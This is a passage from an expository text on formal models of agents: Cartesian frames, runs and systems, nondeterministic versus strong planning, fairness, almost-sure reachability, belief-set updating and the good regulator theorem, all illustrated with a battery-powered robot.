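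Frames can also describe an agent that might not have existed. We can add a third column to the table for an environment in which nobody built the robot. Every row leads to the same world in that column, so the robot no longer controls anything, meaning there is no property it can both ensure and prevent. It can still ensure that if somebody built it, it gets home.

Many frames fit the same worlds. If we swap the rows and columns, the weather becomes the agent. We can also treat the decision to leave the dock as part of the environment, which gives a frame for whatever part of the robot decides how often to work. An agent in this theory is therefore a set of options and need not be an object with a location or lifespan.

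### A local state in a set of runs

Computer scientists who study distributed systems add less to the history set. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi set out their framework in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). A *global state* consists of a state of the environment and a *local state* for each agent. A *run* is a history that gives the global state at each moment, and a *system* is a non-empty set of runs. An agent is one component of the global state. Two moments look the same to the agent if its local state is the same at both, even if they belong to different runs.

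The counting robot's local state is its counter, and its place and charge belong to the environment. The counter is at 3 when the robot has finished working, whether it has 3 or 2 units of charge left and whether this is its first outing or its hundredth, so the robot can't distinguish these moments.

The framework represents action with a *protocol*, a rule that assigns to each local state a non-empty set of actions the agent may take. The counting robot's protocol permits exactly one action in each local state. A looser protocol could permit both staying and leaving when the counter is at 1. Because a protocol depends only on the local state, none can make the counting robot work a second time just when it has 3 units left.

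A system can be any non-empty set of runs, so it doesn't have to come from a transition relation. For example, we can use just the two histories that are possible under fixed weather, without adding the weather to the state. A local state doesn't have to occur with every state of the environment. A system can also include several agents, so two robots in the same field each have a local state within one global state. But the set of runs alone doesn't specify how information gets from the environment into a local state, as the interface between coupled machines does.

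### Comparing what they take as given

| Description | What we have to supply | Where the agent's options are | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled machines | a boundary and an interface | nowhere, since the program fixes each action | steps in which the agent acts before it senses |
| Controller | the variables it touches | in the choice between controllers | not needed for the general theorem |
| Cartesian frame | the options | in the rows | none |
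| Runs and systems | a local state | in the protocol, if we add one | a moment-by-moment order in every run |

Describing the agent and its environment as coupled machines requires the most assumptions, and we can derive the other three descriptions from this one. We get a controller by listing all the sequences of actions and sensor values that the agent's machine permits. We get a set of runs by starting the coupled machines in their permitted joint states and calling x the local state. A Cartesian frame takes more work because we have to make a row for every program the robot might have run.

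We also have to remove the uncertainty from the environment's steps, because a frame gives exactly one world for each pair of row and column. If each of two work steps can independently use 1 or 2 units, the frame needs four columns instead of the two for dry and wet weather. The uncertainty is now about which column is the real one.

The reverse direction loses information, because a frame doesn't specify which part of the world makes the choice. The robot's table would be the same if a distant operator chose the row by radio, but someone deciding what to repair when the robot behaves badly needs to know whether the robot or the operator made the choice.

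### The observer's boundary and the agent's freedom

On Virgo and colleagues' account, an observer chooses which system to treat as an agent, where its boundary lies, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. One may object that the agent therefore isn't really in the model. Virgo and colleagues reply that the choices aren't arbitrary, because an interpretation only works if the dynamics contain the right patterns, and those patterns are real. The battery example supports them. Both boundaries give the same transitions, so observers who draw different boundaries must agree about what will happen to the robot. They can disagree only about whether to call a falling charge a change in the robot or in its surroundings.

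They also suggest ways to do without the observer. One could study every possible division of a system at once, or score the divisions and choose the best. One could also argue from biology that an organism's survival matters more than any other goal, and define the desired states as those in which the system still exists. That might favour putting the battery inside the robot. None of these proposals yet picks out a boundary in a given history set.

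Garrabrant doesn't try to pick out an agent. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an interview with Filan, he explains how he hopes to carry Cartesian frames over to factored sets. A *factorisation* of a set is a collection of ways to divide it up, where choosing one part from each division always singles out exactly one element. Dividing the robot's 12 states by place and by charge is an example.

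In this setting, a part of an agent is a *subagent* if we learn nothing more about the world from the part's choices once we know the whole agent's choices. A planning routine inside the robot would qualify if it affected the world only through the robot's movements. Filan points out that the definition still holds if we swap the subagent and the world, and asks whether restricting what counts as an agent would break this symmetry. Garrabrant answers that it could, but he sees no good reason to want such a restriction, since part of his aim is to avoid deciding what counts as an agent. His position is consistent, but it doesn't help someone who has a history set and wants to find the agents in it.

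The other objection is that nobody has free options in a deterministic world. If the robot runs a fixed program, only one row of its table can happen, and the program settled which one before the outing began. The objection is strongest against Cartesian frames, which take free choice as basic and so don't apply directly to deterministic laws. Garrabrant presents a frame as a first-person perspective laid over a third-person set of worlds. The frame describes the agent's options, and what the agent actually does can be added separately later. Virgo and colleagues avoid the problem by not assuming any freedom. They speak of selecting actions, but in their theory r and u only describe how one physical system affects another.

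Both replies seem right but incomplete, and the battery robot shows how they fit together. From (field, 4), the robot can either work or return only if we leave its program out of the model, just as there were two possible charges only because we left out the weather. An outside observer can take either view, depending on how much of the program they know. The robot has to choose while its program is running, and if its model includes that program, the model rules out some of the options the robot is comparing.

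## How these models differ from nondeterministic automata

In the battery robot's model, the robot's choice only partly determines what happens next. Transitions in a nondeterministic automaton have the same form, but the automaton accepts an input if at least one possible run accepts it. An agent that applied this rule to its world model would badly overestimate its safety, because it would count a plan as safe if even one possible outcome was safe.

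### One good run is enough for an automaton

A *nondeterministic finite automaton* reads a word one letter at a time and accepts or rejects it. *Part 1*, a set of course notes from Radford University, defines one by five parts: a finite set of states, a finite alphabet, a start state, a set of accept states, and a function that gives a set of next states for each state and letter. The function may also allow steps that read no letter. A run is one way of following the transitions while reading the word. The automaton accepts the word if at least one run ends in an accept state, and notes from Georgia Tech stress that the number of rejecting runs doesn't matter.

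We can turn the robot's world into such an automaton. The letters are the commands "field" and "dock", the start state is (dock, 5), and the accept states are those in which the robot is at the dock with some charge left. The word "field, field, field, dock" makes the robot leave, work twice and return.

| Charge used by the two work steps | Charge in the field | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 4, 3, 2 | (dock, 1) |
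| 1, then 2 | 4, 3, 1 | (dock, 0) |
| 2, then 1 | 4, 2, 1 | (dock, 0) |
| 2, then 2 | 4, 2, 0 | (field, 0) |

The automaton accepts the word because the run in the first row is accepting. But the word is a bad plan for the robot, since the other three runs end with a flat battery.

Automata theorists count only the best run because they use an automaton to describe a set of words, and a bad run does no harm. A run can even get stuck. In the University of Chicago's *CMSC 28000 — Lecture 6*, a missing transition gives the empty set of next states, which doesn't change the set of states the automaton could be in. But a robot with a flat battery is still in the world, so its run still counts.

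A plan guarantees a result only if every run has that result. The newsletter Computer Things calls nondeterminism angelic when one good choice is enough for success and demonic when one bad choice is enough for failure. Both cases can be checked by tracking the whole set of possible states, which is known as the subset construction. After the word above, the possible final states are (dock, 1), (dock, 0) and (field, 0). The automaton accepts the word because *at least one* of these is an accept state, but the plan isn't guaranteed to succeed because not *all* of them are. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) calls a plan *weak* if it has a chance of reaching the goal and *strong* if it is guaranteed to. The word is a weak plan for getting home with charge, but not a strong one.

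### Helpful and hostile steps in one model

If the robot chooses its actions as it goes along, its model must distinguish the robot's choices from outcomes that depend on the field. Only one of the robot's options needs to be good at each choice, but every outcome that depends on the field has to be good.

Computer scientists model this as a game on a graph. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which each vertex belongs to one of two players. A token moves along the edges, and the owner of its current vertex chooses the next edge. The robot owns (field, 4), where it can choose "return" or "work". Choosing "work" takes the token to an extra vertex owned by the opponent, who then moves it to (field, 3) or (field, 2). The robot wins from a vertex if it has a policy that reaches the goal whatever the opponent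 does.

We can find the winning vertices by working backwards from the goal. We add each robot vertex that has at least one edge into the set found so far, and each opponent vertex whose edges all lead into it, until none are left to add. If the goal is to be at the dock with some charge, we first add the field states with 2 or more units, because the robot can return from them. We can then add the "work" vertex after (field, 4), since both its edges lead to such states, but not the one after (field, 3), which has an edge to (field, 1).

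Helmert and Nebel (2007), in *Principles of AI Planning*, describe strong plans as winning strategies against an opponent. Such a strategy wins whatever the opponent picks, which means that the plan works for every permitted outcome. Using this method doesn't require believing that the environment is hostile. Whether an agent should judge its options by their worst outcomes, as the maximin rule does, is a separate question. But the game must specify who decides each step, and the transition relation doesn't include that information.

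### What may happen and what must be available

Even if we know that the robot chooses the step, a pair in the relation can be ambiguous. Suppose the dock has a gate that is sometimes locked, and the model leaves out the lock. The model has to permit the step from (field, 4) to (dock, 3) because the gate may be open, but the robot may be unable to take it.

In the late 1980s Larsen and Thomsen introduced *modal transition systems*, which have two kinds of transitions. *May* transitions are allowed. *Must* transitions have to be available in every system that fits the description, although they don't have to happen. Every must transition is therefore also a may transition. Returning through the gate is a may transition but not a must transition.

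We can *refine* such a description by settling what it leaves open. A refinement has to keep every must transition and can't add any transition that the description didn't already allow. If we learn that the gate never locks, returning becomes a must transition, and if we learn that the gate is welded shut, we delete that transition. When every remaining may transition is also a must transition, we have an ordinary transition system.

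To guarantee a result, an agent should rely only on must transitions for its own actions, but prepare for every may transition that the world could make. Leaving out detail can therefore be unsafe, because hiding a variable can add transitions. Extra transitions for the world only make the robot too cautious, but extra transitions for the robot may lead it to plan a move it can't make, such as going home through a locked gate.

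### The same histories but different choices

Process algebra, a notation for describing systems by the steps they take, has two standard examples, a(b+c) and ab+ac. In a(b+c), step a comes first, and then both b and c are available. The expression ab+ac has two different a steps, one followed only by b and the other only by c.

Let a be leaving the dock, b working and c returning. In the world a(b+c), the robot reaches the field and can then either work or return. In ab+ac, either the wheels or the tool jams on the way out. If the wheels jam, the robot can only work, and if the tool jams, it can only return. Both worlds permit the same two sequences of steps, "leave, work" and "leave, return", but the robot is sure of being able to return only in a(b+c).

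Hennessy–Milner logic can express the difference. Slides from the University of Minho define its two operators: ⟨a⟩φ means that some a step leads to a state where φ holds, and [a]φ means that every a step does. The formula [a]⟨c⟩true means that returning (c) is possible after every way of leaving (a). It is true of a(b+c) and false of ab+ac. It also has the form of a guarantee in a game, where "every" covers the outcomes the world determines and "some" covers the robot's choices.

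To compare whole systems in this way, we look for a *bisimulation*. This is a relation R between the states of two systems such that, whenever p R q,

1. for every step a from p to some p′, there is a step a from q to some q′ with p′ R q′, and
2. for every step a from q to some q′, there is a step a from p to some p′ with p′ R q′.

Two systems are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates their initial states. Suppose a bisimulation R relates the initial states of a(b+c) and ab+ac. In ab+ac, the robot can leave and jam its wheels. The only matching step in a(b+c) leads to the state where both b and c are available, so R must relate that state to the jammed one. But c isn't available in the jammed state, so R can't be a bisimulation, and the two systems aren't bisimilar.

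This difference doesn't appear in the sequences because they leave out the state of the wheels and the tool. Including that state would give the two worlds different sequences. Hiding a variable can lose information needed to choose an action, even when it adds no sequences. The loss matters here because the world determines which part jams. If the robot could choose the part, it would jam its tool and drive home.

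### Ruling out endless bad luck

Sometimes no plan can guarantee success against every permitted outcome. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with three vertices. The only edge from v₁ leads to v₂, v₂ has edges to v₁ and v₃, and v₃ is the goal. These could represent a robot standing in front of a charger (v₁), trying to plug in (v₂) and charging (v₃). If the plug slips, the robot is back at v₁. An opponent who controls v₂ can make the plug slip every time, so no strong plan exists. If v₂ is random and the plug holds with any fixed probability above 0, the robot will reach v₃ with probability 1 by trying again.

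A *fairness assumption* gives the same conclusion without a probability. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) defines a history as fair if each state that occurs infinitely often is followed infinitely often by each of its possible successors under the agent's policy. The history v₁, v₂, v₁, v₂, … isn't fair, because v₂ keeps occurring and v₃ never follows. Every fair history reaches the goal. No transition relation on the same states can express this assumption, just as none can express the rule that the robot can't stay at the dock forever.

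Plans that rely on retrying are called *strong cyclic*. According to Cimatti and colleagues, an execution of such a plan can always still terminate, and if it does, it has reached the goal. Rodriguez and colleagues express this in terms of states, saying that the policy can still reach the goal from any state it may reach. They prove that this is equivalent to every fair history reaching the goal.

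For example, suppose the battery robot wants to get through a work step that uses only 1 unit of charge, so its goal is (field, 3). It starts at (dock, 5) and follows this policy:

| State | Act | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|
| (dock, 5) | leave | (field, 4) |
| (field, 4) | work | (field, 3), (field, 2) |
| (field, 2) | return | (dock, 1) |
| (dock, 1) | stay and recharge | (dock, 5) |

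The policy is strong cyclic, because each of the four states has a path to (field, 3), but it isn't strong, since every work step may use 2 units. If the robot worked again at (field, 2), it would have 1 or 0 units left and could no longer reach the goal.

To find such policies, a planner can first delete every state with no path to the goal, which here means (field, 1) and the two states with charge 0. It then deletes every act that might lead to a deleted state, such as working at (field, 2). Deleting those acts may leave other states with no path to the goal, so the planner repeats both steps until nothing changes. In this example one round is enough.

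Fairness is a substantial assumption, and it can be false. If the weather never changes and the robot follows its fixed program, only two histories can happen, one for each kind of weather. Neither is fair under the relation that leaves out the weather, so the assumption excludes both.

Rodriguez and colleagues let the modeller choose which actions to treat as fair. For example, the modeller could treat the robot's plugging in as fair and its use of charge as hostile. The modeller can also make an assumption conditional, for instance that plugging in eventually works if the robot bumps into the charger only finitely often.

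### When a probability of one needs no probabilities

Retrying worked at v₂ for any fixed probability above 0, and this generalises. A *Markov decision process* assigns each state-action pair a probability distribution over next states. The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above 0. Replacing every distribution with its support gives a possibilistic model. If there are finitely many states and actions, the supports alone determine whether some policy reaches a goal with probability 1, or *almost surely*. Chatterjee and colleagues identify this with strong cyclic planning.

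If the plug holds with probability p on each attempt at v₂, the chance that it slips n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1/2, the chance of ten failures in a row is 1/1024. When p is 1/1000, the chance of a thousand failures in a row is still about 37 percent, but the chance of ten thousand is below 1 in 20,000. For any p above 0, the chance of n failures in a row approaches 0 as n grows.

The general argument is similar. Suppose a strong cyclic policy may visit n states. Each has a path to the goal of at most n − 1 steps, and the chance of following that path is a product of positive numbers. There are finitely many states, so the smallest of these products, q, is also positive. Wherever the agent starts among these states, it misses the goal in n − 1 steps with probability at most 1 − q. The chance of missing it in k successive blocks of n − 1 steps is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which goes to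 0 as k grows. Conversely, if the policy may reach a state with no path to the goal, it does so with positive probability, and the chance of success is below 1. The argument depends only on which probabilities are positive.

Hart, Sharir and Pnueli (1983) had already noticed this in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*. They prove that certain randomised programs finish almost surely, and remark that the proof depends on the topology of the transitions and not on the values of the probabilities. The result also covers goals that the agent has to reach repeatedly, such as recharging. Van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) study such goals in *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs*, where they discard the probabilities at the start and work with a graph.

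Katoen (2018) proves a related theorem in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. Under a fixed policy, a finite system ends up, with probability 1, in a set of states that it can't leave, and then visits all of them infinitely often. If the battery robot tosses a coin to choose between the available acts, the only such sets are the single states (dock, 0) and (field, 0). So the robot will eventually run out of charge, however biased the coin is, as long as both sides can come up.

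Probabilities make even less difference if the goal is to avoid something forever. Raskin and Sankur (2014) note in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* that an agent can then succeed with probability 1 only if it can succeed in every permitted history. This is because any failure happens after finitely many steps, and that sequence of steps has a positive probability. A planner who wants the robot to survive forever with probability 1 must therefore guard against even a run of bad luck with a chance of 1 in 10²⁰, just as a planner without probabilities would.

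### Deadlines, expected times and infinite worlds

A policy that eventually reaches its goal may reach it too late. The policy for reaching (field, 3) takes 2 steps if the first outing succeeds, and each failed outing adds 4 steps. If each work step independently uses only 1 unit with probability p, the expected number of steps is 2 + 4(1 − p)/p. The robot can make three attempts in ten steps, so its chance of success by then is 1 − (1 − p)³.

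| p | Chance of success eventually | Chance within 10 steps | Expected number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 1 | 0.999 | 2.4 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 0.271 | 38 |
| 1/1000 | 1 | 0.003 | 3,998 |

The supports are the same in all three rows. We can tell from them that success within ten steps is possible but not certain, and that the expected time is finite, but we need p to calculate the figures in the last two columns.

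In infinite worlds, whether an event has probability 1 can depend on the transition probabilities. Katoen's example is a random walk, which we can picture as a queue that grows by one job with probability p at each step and otherwise shrinks by one. The queue eventually empties with probability 1 if p is at most 1/2, but has a positive chance of never emptying if p is larger. Starting from one job, the chance x that it ever empties satisfies x = (1 − p) + px², because after growing to two jobs it has to shrink by one twice. For p = 2/3 this chance is 1/2. Yet the permitted transitions are the same for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The argument for finite worlds fails here because a queue of n jobs needs at least n steps to empty, so no single positive q works for all queue lengths.

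At p = 1/2, the queue empties with probability 1, but the expected time is infinite. If the expected time from one job were a finite number h, the expected time from two jobs would be 2h, so h = 1 + ½ · 2h = 1 + h, which is impossible. *Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs* (Chatterjee, Fu and colleagues, 2015) therefore treats finishing with probability 1 and finishing in finite expected time as separate questions.

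*Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) explains that a system is *decisive* for a goal if it almost surely reaches either the goal or a state from which the goal is unreachable. For such systems, even infinite ones, *Decisive Markov Chains* (2007) finds that questions about whether a probability is 0 or 1 often reduce to questions about the graph. But the queue is decisive only if p is at most 1/2, so we need to know whether p is in that range before we can rely on the graph alone.

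A hidden variable can cause the same problem in a model that looks finite. Suppose the charger's plug wears out, so the first attempt works with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, the third with 1/16 and so on. Every attempt can still work, so the graph on v₁, v₂ and v₃ is unchanged. But the probability that no attempt ever works is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which is 1/2.

Raskin and Sankur study agents that don't know which of two sets of probabilities governs their world. Suppose the season is either dry or wet and never changes, and work uses 2 units of charge one time in ten in a dry season and nine times in ten in a wet one. The robot must fit dry-weather or wet-weather tyres, which it can't change afterwards, and it reaches its goal only with the right ones. If it first counts how often work uses 2 units over enough outings, it can bring its chance of success in either season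 as close to 1 as it likes, though never to exactly 1. If work used 2 units equally often in both seasons, counting wouldn't help, and no policy could give the robot a better than even chance in both. A work step has the same two permitted outcomes in all of these cases.

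## What an agent inside such a world can know

A battery robot without a charge gauge can't tell whether a work step used 1 or 2 units of charge. It can still use the transition relation, its own actions and anything it observes to work out which states are possible. These states form its *belief set*. If the belief set contains the true state, the robot knows whatever holds in every state in the set.

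### Updating a belief set

After each act, the robot finds all the states that the act could lead to from any state in its belief set, and keeps the ones that fit its new observation. Suppose a gauge reads "low" at charges up to 2 and "fine" above that. The robot starts at the dock with a full battery, so its belief set is {(dock, 5)}. Leaving changes this to {(field, 4)}. Working could then lead to (field, 3) or (field, 2), and if the gauge reads "fine", only (field, 3) remains.

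Virgo and colleagues write this rule as a formula for deterministic environments. Let B be the belief set, a the act and s the sensor value, and let f(z, a) be the pair of next state and sensor value that results from doing a in state z. Then

update(B, a, s) = {z′ : (z′, s) = f(z, a) for some z in B}.

If the model permits several outcomes, f(z, a) is a set of such pairs, and we replace "=" with "∈".

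If the belief set contains the true state and the model permits what actually happens, the updated set contains the new true state. The actual next state and observation form one of the permitted pairs, so the update keeps that state. This guarantee doesn't depend on how often any transition or observation occurs.

An observation can also reveal what happened earlier. Suppose a robot without a gauge leaves with a full battery, works twice and tries to return. Its belief set then contains the three final states we found earlier: (dock, 1), (dock, 0) and (field, 0). If the robot is still running, its charge isn't 0, so it is in state (dock, 1) and both work steps must have used 1 unit. If it can update its beliefs only while it has charge, it doesn't need a sensor to rule out the other two states. But to infer what the work steps used, it needs some record of its past, because the belief set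 contains only present states.

### How much memory a belief set takes

Automata theorists use the same sets in the subset construction, which goes back to Rabin and Scott (1959). Each set of states of a nondeterministic automaton becomes a single state of a deterministic one. Similarly, the robot's belief set, act and observation determine its next belief set, even though they don't determine the world's next state. An automaton with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states, including the empty set, so the robot's 12 combinations of place and charge give 4,096 sets.

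The robot could store any of these with 12 bits, one for each combination. But a world described by 40 yes-or-no properties has about a trillion states, and one bit for each would take about 137 gigabytes. An agent with m possible memory states can have at most m different belief sets, because its memory state determines its belief set. So an agent that is much smaller than its environment can have very few of the possible sets.

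Control engineers have a similar problem with continuous quantities such as position and speed, where a belief set can have any shape. Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, assumed only bounds on the disturbances and measurement errors of a linear system, and estimated its state as a set. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), who credit Witsenhausen with the first work of this kind, studied two kinds of bounds.

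If the weighted squares of a linear system's initial error, disturbances and measurement errors add up to at most 1 over time, the set of possible states is exactly an ellipsoid. In three dimensions nine numbers describe it, three for the centre and six for the size and shape, however many observations the agent has made. The centre obeys the same equations as the estimate of a Kalman filter, the standard probabilistic method for such systems. Norton points out that Kalman's original derivation doesn't assume any particular distribution either, but the filter still needs variances, whereas the set method needs only bounds.

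The limit of 1 applies to the errors combined, so a surprising reading can shrink the set. Suppose that x is constant, that we take one reading z, and that x² + (z − x)² ≤ 1. A reading of 1 leaves every x from 0 to 1. A reading of 1.4, which is further from the expected value of 0, leaves only the values from 0.6 to 0.8, because even the best-fitting x, 0.7, gives a sum of 0.98. In the corresponding Kalman filter, the variance of the estimate is the same whatever the reading.

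In Bertsekas and Rhodes's second problem, which they consider more important in practice, each disturbance and error has its own limit at every moment. The exact set of possible states generally isn't an ellipsoid and is hard to describe with finitely many numbers, so they calculate an ellipsoid that contains all the possible states and may also include impossible ones.

### The good regulator theorem for embodied agents

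In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Virgo and colleagues note that the 1970 proof covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. They prove a theorem about all regulators, but with a different notion of a model. It is enough that an observer can treat the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which the regulator updates consistently. The regulator doesn't have to behave like a simplified copy of the system.

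We can see how this works with a robot that has no gauge and only four memory values. It is the counting robot from earlier, except that its memory values are names instead of numbers.

| Memory | Next act | Possible place and charge |
|---|---|---|
| ready | leave | (dock, 5) |
| out | work | (field, 4) |
| worked | return | (field, 3), (field, 2) |
| charging | recharge | (dock, 2), (dock, 1) |

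The table contains six joint states of memory, place and charge. No permitted transition leads out of this set, so it is *forward-closed*.

Suppose we want the robot's charge to stay above 0. The *good set* G contains all joint states where it does. A *regulating set* R is a non-empty, forward-closed set inside G, and an agent is a *good regulator* if at least one such set exists. The six states form a regulating set, so the robot is a good regulator. The definition requires success only from some starting states, since even a good thermostat can't control the temperature of a house that is on fire.

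Now let x be a state of the agent and y a state of its environment. The observer attributes to the agent the belief set

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

For the robot, these are the sets in the last column of the table. When its memory is at "worked", it believes that it is in the field with 3 or 2 units of charge, so it is sure that it has enough to get home but not sure that it has 3 units.

For ψ to count as beliefs, it has to change as beliefs should. As before, r(x) is the agent's action in state x, and u(x, s) is its next state after sensor value s. Virgo and colleagues call ψ a *consistent belief map* if, for every x and s,

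update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

The new belief set must contain every state that the update rule leaves, but it may contain others too, so an agent can forget things. Forgetting doesn't make a true belief false, because adding states to a set can't remove the true one. It can be sensible if the agent no longer needs the information. For example, a robot doesn't need to tell (field, 3) from (field, 2), because it has to go home from both. Working again from either could leave it without enough charge to return.

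The main step in the proof is that R is forward-closed exactly when ψ is a consistent belief map. In the deterministic case, e(y, a) is the pair of next environment state and sensor value after action a.

1. R is forward-closed exactly when, for every (x, y) in R with (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)), the next joint state (u(x, s), y′) is also in R.
2. By the definition of ψ, this means that for every x and every y in ψ(x), the resulting y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)).
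3. For any given x and s, the states y′ that can result from some y in ψ(x) together with the sensor value s form the set update(ψ(x), r(x), s). So the second statement holds exactly when this set is always inside ψ(u(x, s)), which is the definition of consistency.

To express the agent's goal, let φ(x) be the set of environment states y for which (x, y) is in G. Then R is inside G exactly when ψ(x) is inside φ(x) for every x, and R is non-empty exactly when ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x. Combining the three equivalences, R is a regulating set exactly when ψ is consistent, is non-empty for some x, and always lies inside φ. This means that the agent believes at each step that its goal is met, and its model implies that the goal will still be met after the next step.

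Virgo and colleagues prove this only for deterministic systems, but the battery robot's work step has two permitted outcomes. If we again let e(y, a) be a non-empty set of pairs and replace "(y′, s) = e(y, r(x))" with "(y′, s) ∈ e(y, r(x))" throughout, each of the three steps still holds in both directions. The extension to possibilistic systems is therefore straightforward, as Virgo and colleagues say.

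Baltieri and colleagues, whose possibilistic machines Virgo and colleagues have in mind, don't prove the extension themselves. Their theorem also starts from a deterministic world, and the description of that world becomes set-valued only because it groups together states that correspond to the same controller state. The theorem concerns controllers that stop responding to the system they control once everything has reached the target states. Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. For example, if noise keeps moving the system around within a permitted margin, the controller has to keep responding.

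Under that assumption, the controller's states form a model of the whole system, including the controller itself. This is consistent with MIRI's conclusion that a fully detailed self-model can't fit inside an agent's head, because many states of the whole system can correspond to a single state of the controller. The model is also only a mapping that a designer or theorist can write down, and the controller needn't contain a separate mechanism that represents it.

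### What the theorem doesn't require

An agent can have many regulating sets, and each gives it different beliefs. The largest one for the four-memory robot has 20 joint states. In that set, "worked" occurs at the dock with any charge from 1 to 5 and in the field with any charge from 2 to 5, so its belief set has nine members instead of two, although the robot and its behaviour are the same.

If we know that the robot starts at (dock, 5) with its memory at "ready", the six-state set is a natural choice because it contains exactly the joint states that the robot can reach. The resulting belief sets match the definition of knowledge that Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi use for runs and systems, in which an agent knows a fact if the fact holds at every moment that the agent can't distinguish from the present one.

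The robot may run out of charge if its memory is at "ready" when it is actually at (field, 4). Its belief set is then {(dock, 5)}, which is false, and without sensors it can't detect the error. The theorem guarantees that the robot's beliefs change consistently, but they are true only if it starts inside R.

The beliefs can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so its belief set never changes. Similarly, a robot that never leaves the dock keeps its charge above 0 forever, and we can attribute to it the permanent belief that it is at the dock with some charge. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. The detective's beliefs depend on what each witness says, while the four-memory robot's beliefs change in a fixed order whatever happens.

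The theorem has to allow trivial beliefs because R and ψ contain the same information in different forms. It therefore doesn't show that a regulator contains anything like a map or a calculation. Conant and Ashby concluded from their own theorem that a designer should always begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues disagree, because a person can make a doorstop without building a model of the door. Virgo and colleagues' theorem is more useful for interpreting an agent that already exists. Once we find a regulating set, we can work out what each internal state implies about the environment.

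### Repeated evidence

Belief sets handle repeated evidence much worse than probabilities do. Suppose the robot has just worked and its belief set is {(field, 3), (field, 2)}. Its gauge always reads "low" at charge 2, but may read either "low" or "fine" at charge 3. Before moving again, the robot checks the gauge three times and gets "low" each time.

Three low readings are possible at both charges, so they don't change the belief set, and neither would a thousand. A single "fine" reading would remove (field, 2). While the world stays the same, repeating an observation never rules out more states.

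Suppose instead that the gauge wrongly reads "low" at charge 3 with probability 1/10, independently each time, and that the two charges were equally likely beforehand. Three low readings have probability 1 at charge 2 and 1/1000 at charge 3, so the probability that the charge is 3 is now 0.001/1.001, or about 0.1 percent. Like the robot with a belief set, the Bayesian robot can't rule out charge 3, but it can conclude that charge 3 is very unlikely, which a belief set can't express.

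Most of this gain depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the gauge has a 1 in 10 chance of being stuck on "low" for the whole outing and otherwise works perfectly. Then the second and third readings add nothing, and the probability of charge 3 stays at 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. A robot that assumed independent errors would underestimate this probability by a factor of about 90. The belief set is the same, and correct, whether the errors are independent or the gauge is stuck.

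Repeated readings can rule out states in a possibilistic model if the model limits the errors in a sequence. If we know that the gauge never misreads more than twice in a row, the third low reading in a row rules out charge 3. To use this limit, the robot has to include the number of consecutive misreadings in each state in its belief set. A fairness assumption wouldn't be enough, because it would imply only that a gauge at charge 3 eventually reads "fine" if the robot keeps checking forever, which is compatible with any finite number of low readings.

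A limit on consecutive misreadings is hard to establish for a real gauge. Tests might show that three misreadings in a row are rare, but a purely possibilistic model cannot represent rarity. The modeller must either permit three misreadings and learn nothing from repeated readings, or forbid them and risk being wrong.

### When no state fits the observation

Suppose the robot has a gauge that shows the exact charge. It leaves with a full battery and works once, and the gauge then reads 1. Its rules allow only 2 or 3 units at that point, so no state fits the reading and its belief set becomes empty.

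Virgo and colleagues call such a reading "subjectively impossible". They point out that a non-empty belief set always makes at least one sensor value possible. If the belief set contains the true state and the model permits everything that can happen, the actual reading is always one of the possible ones. An empty belief set therefore proves that the initial belief, the rule for work steps or the assumption that the gauge is accurate was wrong, but it doesn't show which.

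The same can happen with an ellipsoid. In the earlier example, a reading of 1.5 would leave no possible value of x, because the smallest total, reached at x = 0.75, is 1.125, which is over the limit. Bertsekas and Rhodes note that the set must contain at least one point if the measurements obey the assumed bounds.

The robot can't recover by updating as usual, because an empty belief set has no states to carry forward. Planning with an empty set is also dangerous. A planner that accepts an act whenever it is safe from every state in the belief set will accept every act, because the set contains no state from which an act could be unsafe. The conditions in the good regulator theorem also hold automatically for empty belief sets. This doesn't cause a problem for the theorem, because an agent that starts with a non-empty belief set will keep one as long as its readings are subjectively possible.

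Probabilistic models have the same gap, since conditioning on an observation with probability 0 is undefined, as it was for an action with probability 0. Baltieri and colleagues note that their general definition of Bayesian updating allows any new belief in that case. In Virgo and colleagues' definition, too, an agent may adopt any belief set after an impossible reading and still count as consistent.

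The robot could trust the gauge and start again from the reading alone. Its belief set would then be {(dock, 1), (field, 1)}, or just {(field, 1)} if it can see where it is. It could instead trust its rules, ignore the reading and keep {(field, 3), (field, 2)}. If it doesn't know which to trust, it can take the union of the two sets, which will contain the true state unless both the gauge and the rules were wrong.

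Sometimes the error occurred earlier, and the agent needs a record of past observations to correct it. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car planning to turn across the path of an oncoming car. It can turn safely if the other car is fast, since that car will already have passed, but not if it is slow. The self-driving car assumes that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow, and that a car's type never changes, but from a distance its sensor swaps the two colours.

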